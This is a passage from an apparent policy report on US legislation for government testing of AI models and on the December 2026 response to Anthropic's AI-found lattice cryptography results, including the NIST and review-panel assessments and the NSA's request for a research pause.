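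This would settle whether testing is voluntary, which Order 14409 left in doubt, and would give the national laboratories a clear role. The main drawback is delay, which could be long if the department lacked enough staff to test every model promptly. Companies would also have to trust another agency with their most valuable secrets. Officials can estimate the computing power used for the threshold before anyone has tested a model, but it is a poor guide to danger because a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers may be nearly as capable. The NSA's threshold is based directly on hacking ability, but it is secret.

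Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and FedScoop expects Hassan to lead the Senate committee that oversees DHS. She has said that Congress must act on the results of GAO's test.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

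One AI finding reached federal guidance within days. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data from quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on certain lattice problems that runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than designers of such systems would like. For a problem of size n, such an attack might take about n^(log n) steps instead of 2ⁿ. If n is 256 and the logarithm is base 2, that is 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶.

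The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, promptly assessed the papers. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing data. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards. On December 3, NIST said it had made its own assessment and remained confident in the standards.

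AI companies had also told the government about unpublished weaknesses in encryption already in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these are separate from the lattice results, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). American officials responded that week by urging a faster switch to post-quantum encryption, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". No agency appears to have published its assessment of these weaknesses, so outsiders cannot check the officials' advice or their view of the threat.

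Much of the speed was due to the subject. A computer had checked the lattice proofs step by step, so reviewers could concentrate on what the proofs meant for real systems. NIST was already responsible for the standards, and a remedy was available before the finding was made. Officials could recommend it without estimating the number of attackers, the problem that stalled the infrastructure assessments. A utility told to guard against AI-written email or altered sensor readings has no ready-made replacement to install.

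The government is less settled on what the companies should do next. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. A pause would give more time to replace old encryption only if no one else found the same weaknesses first.
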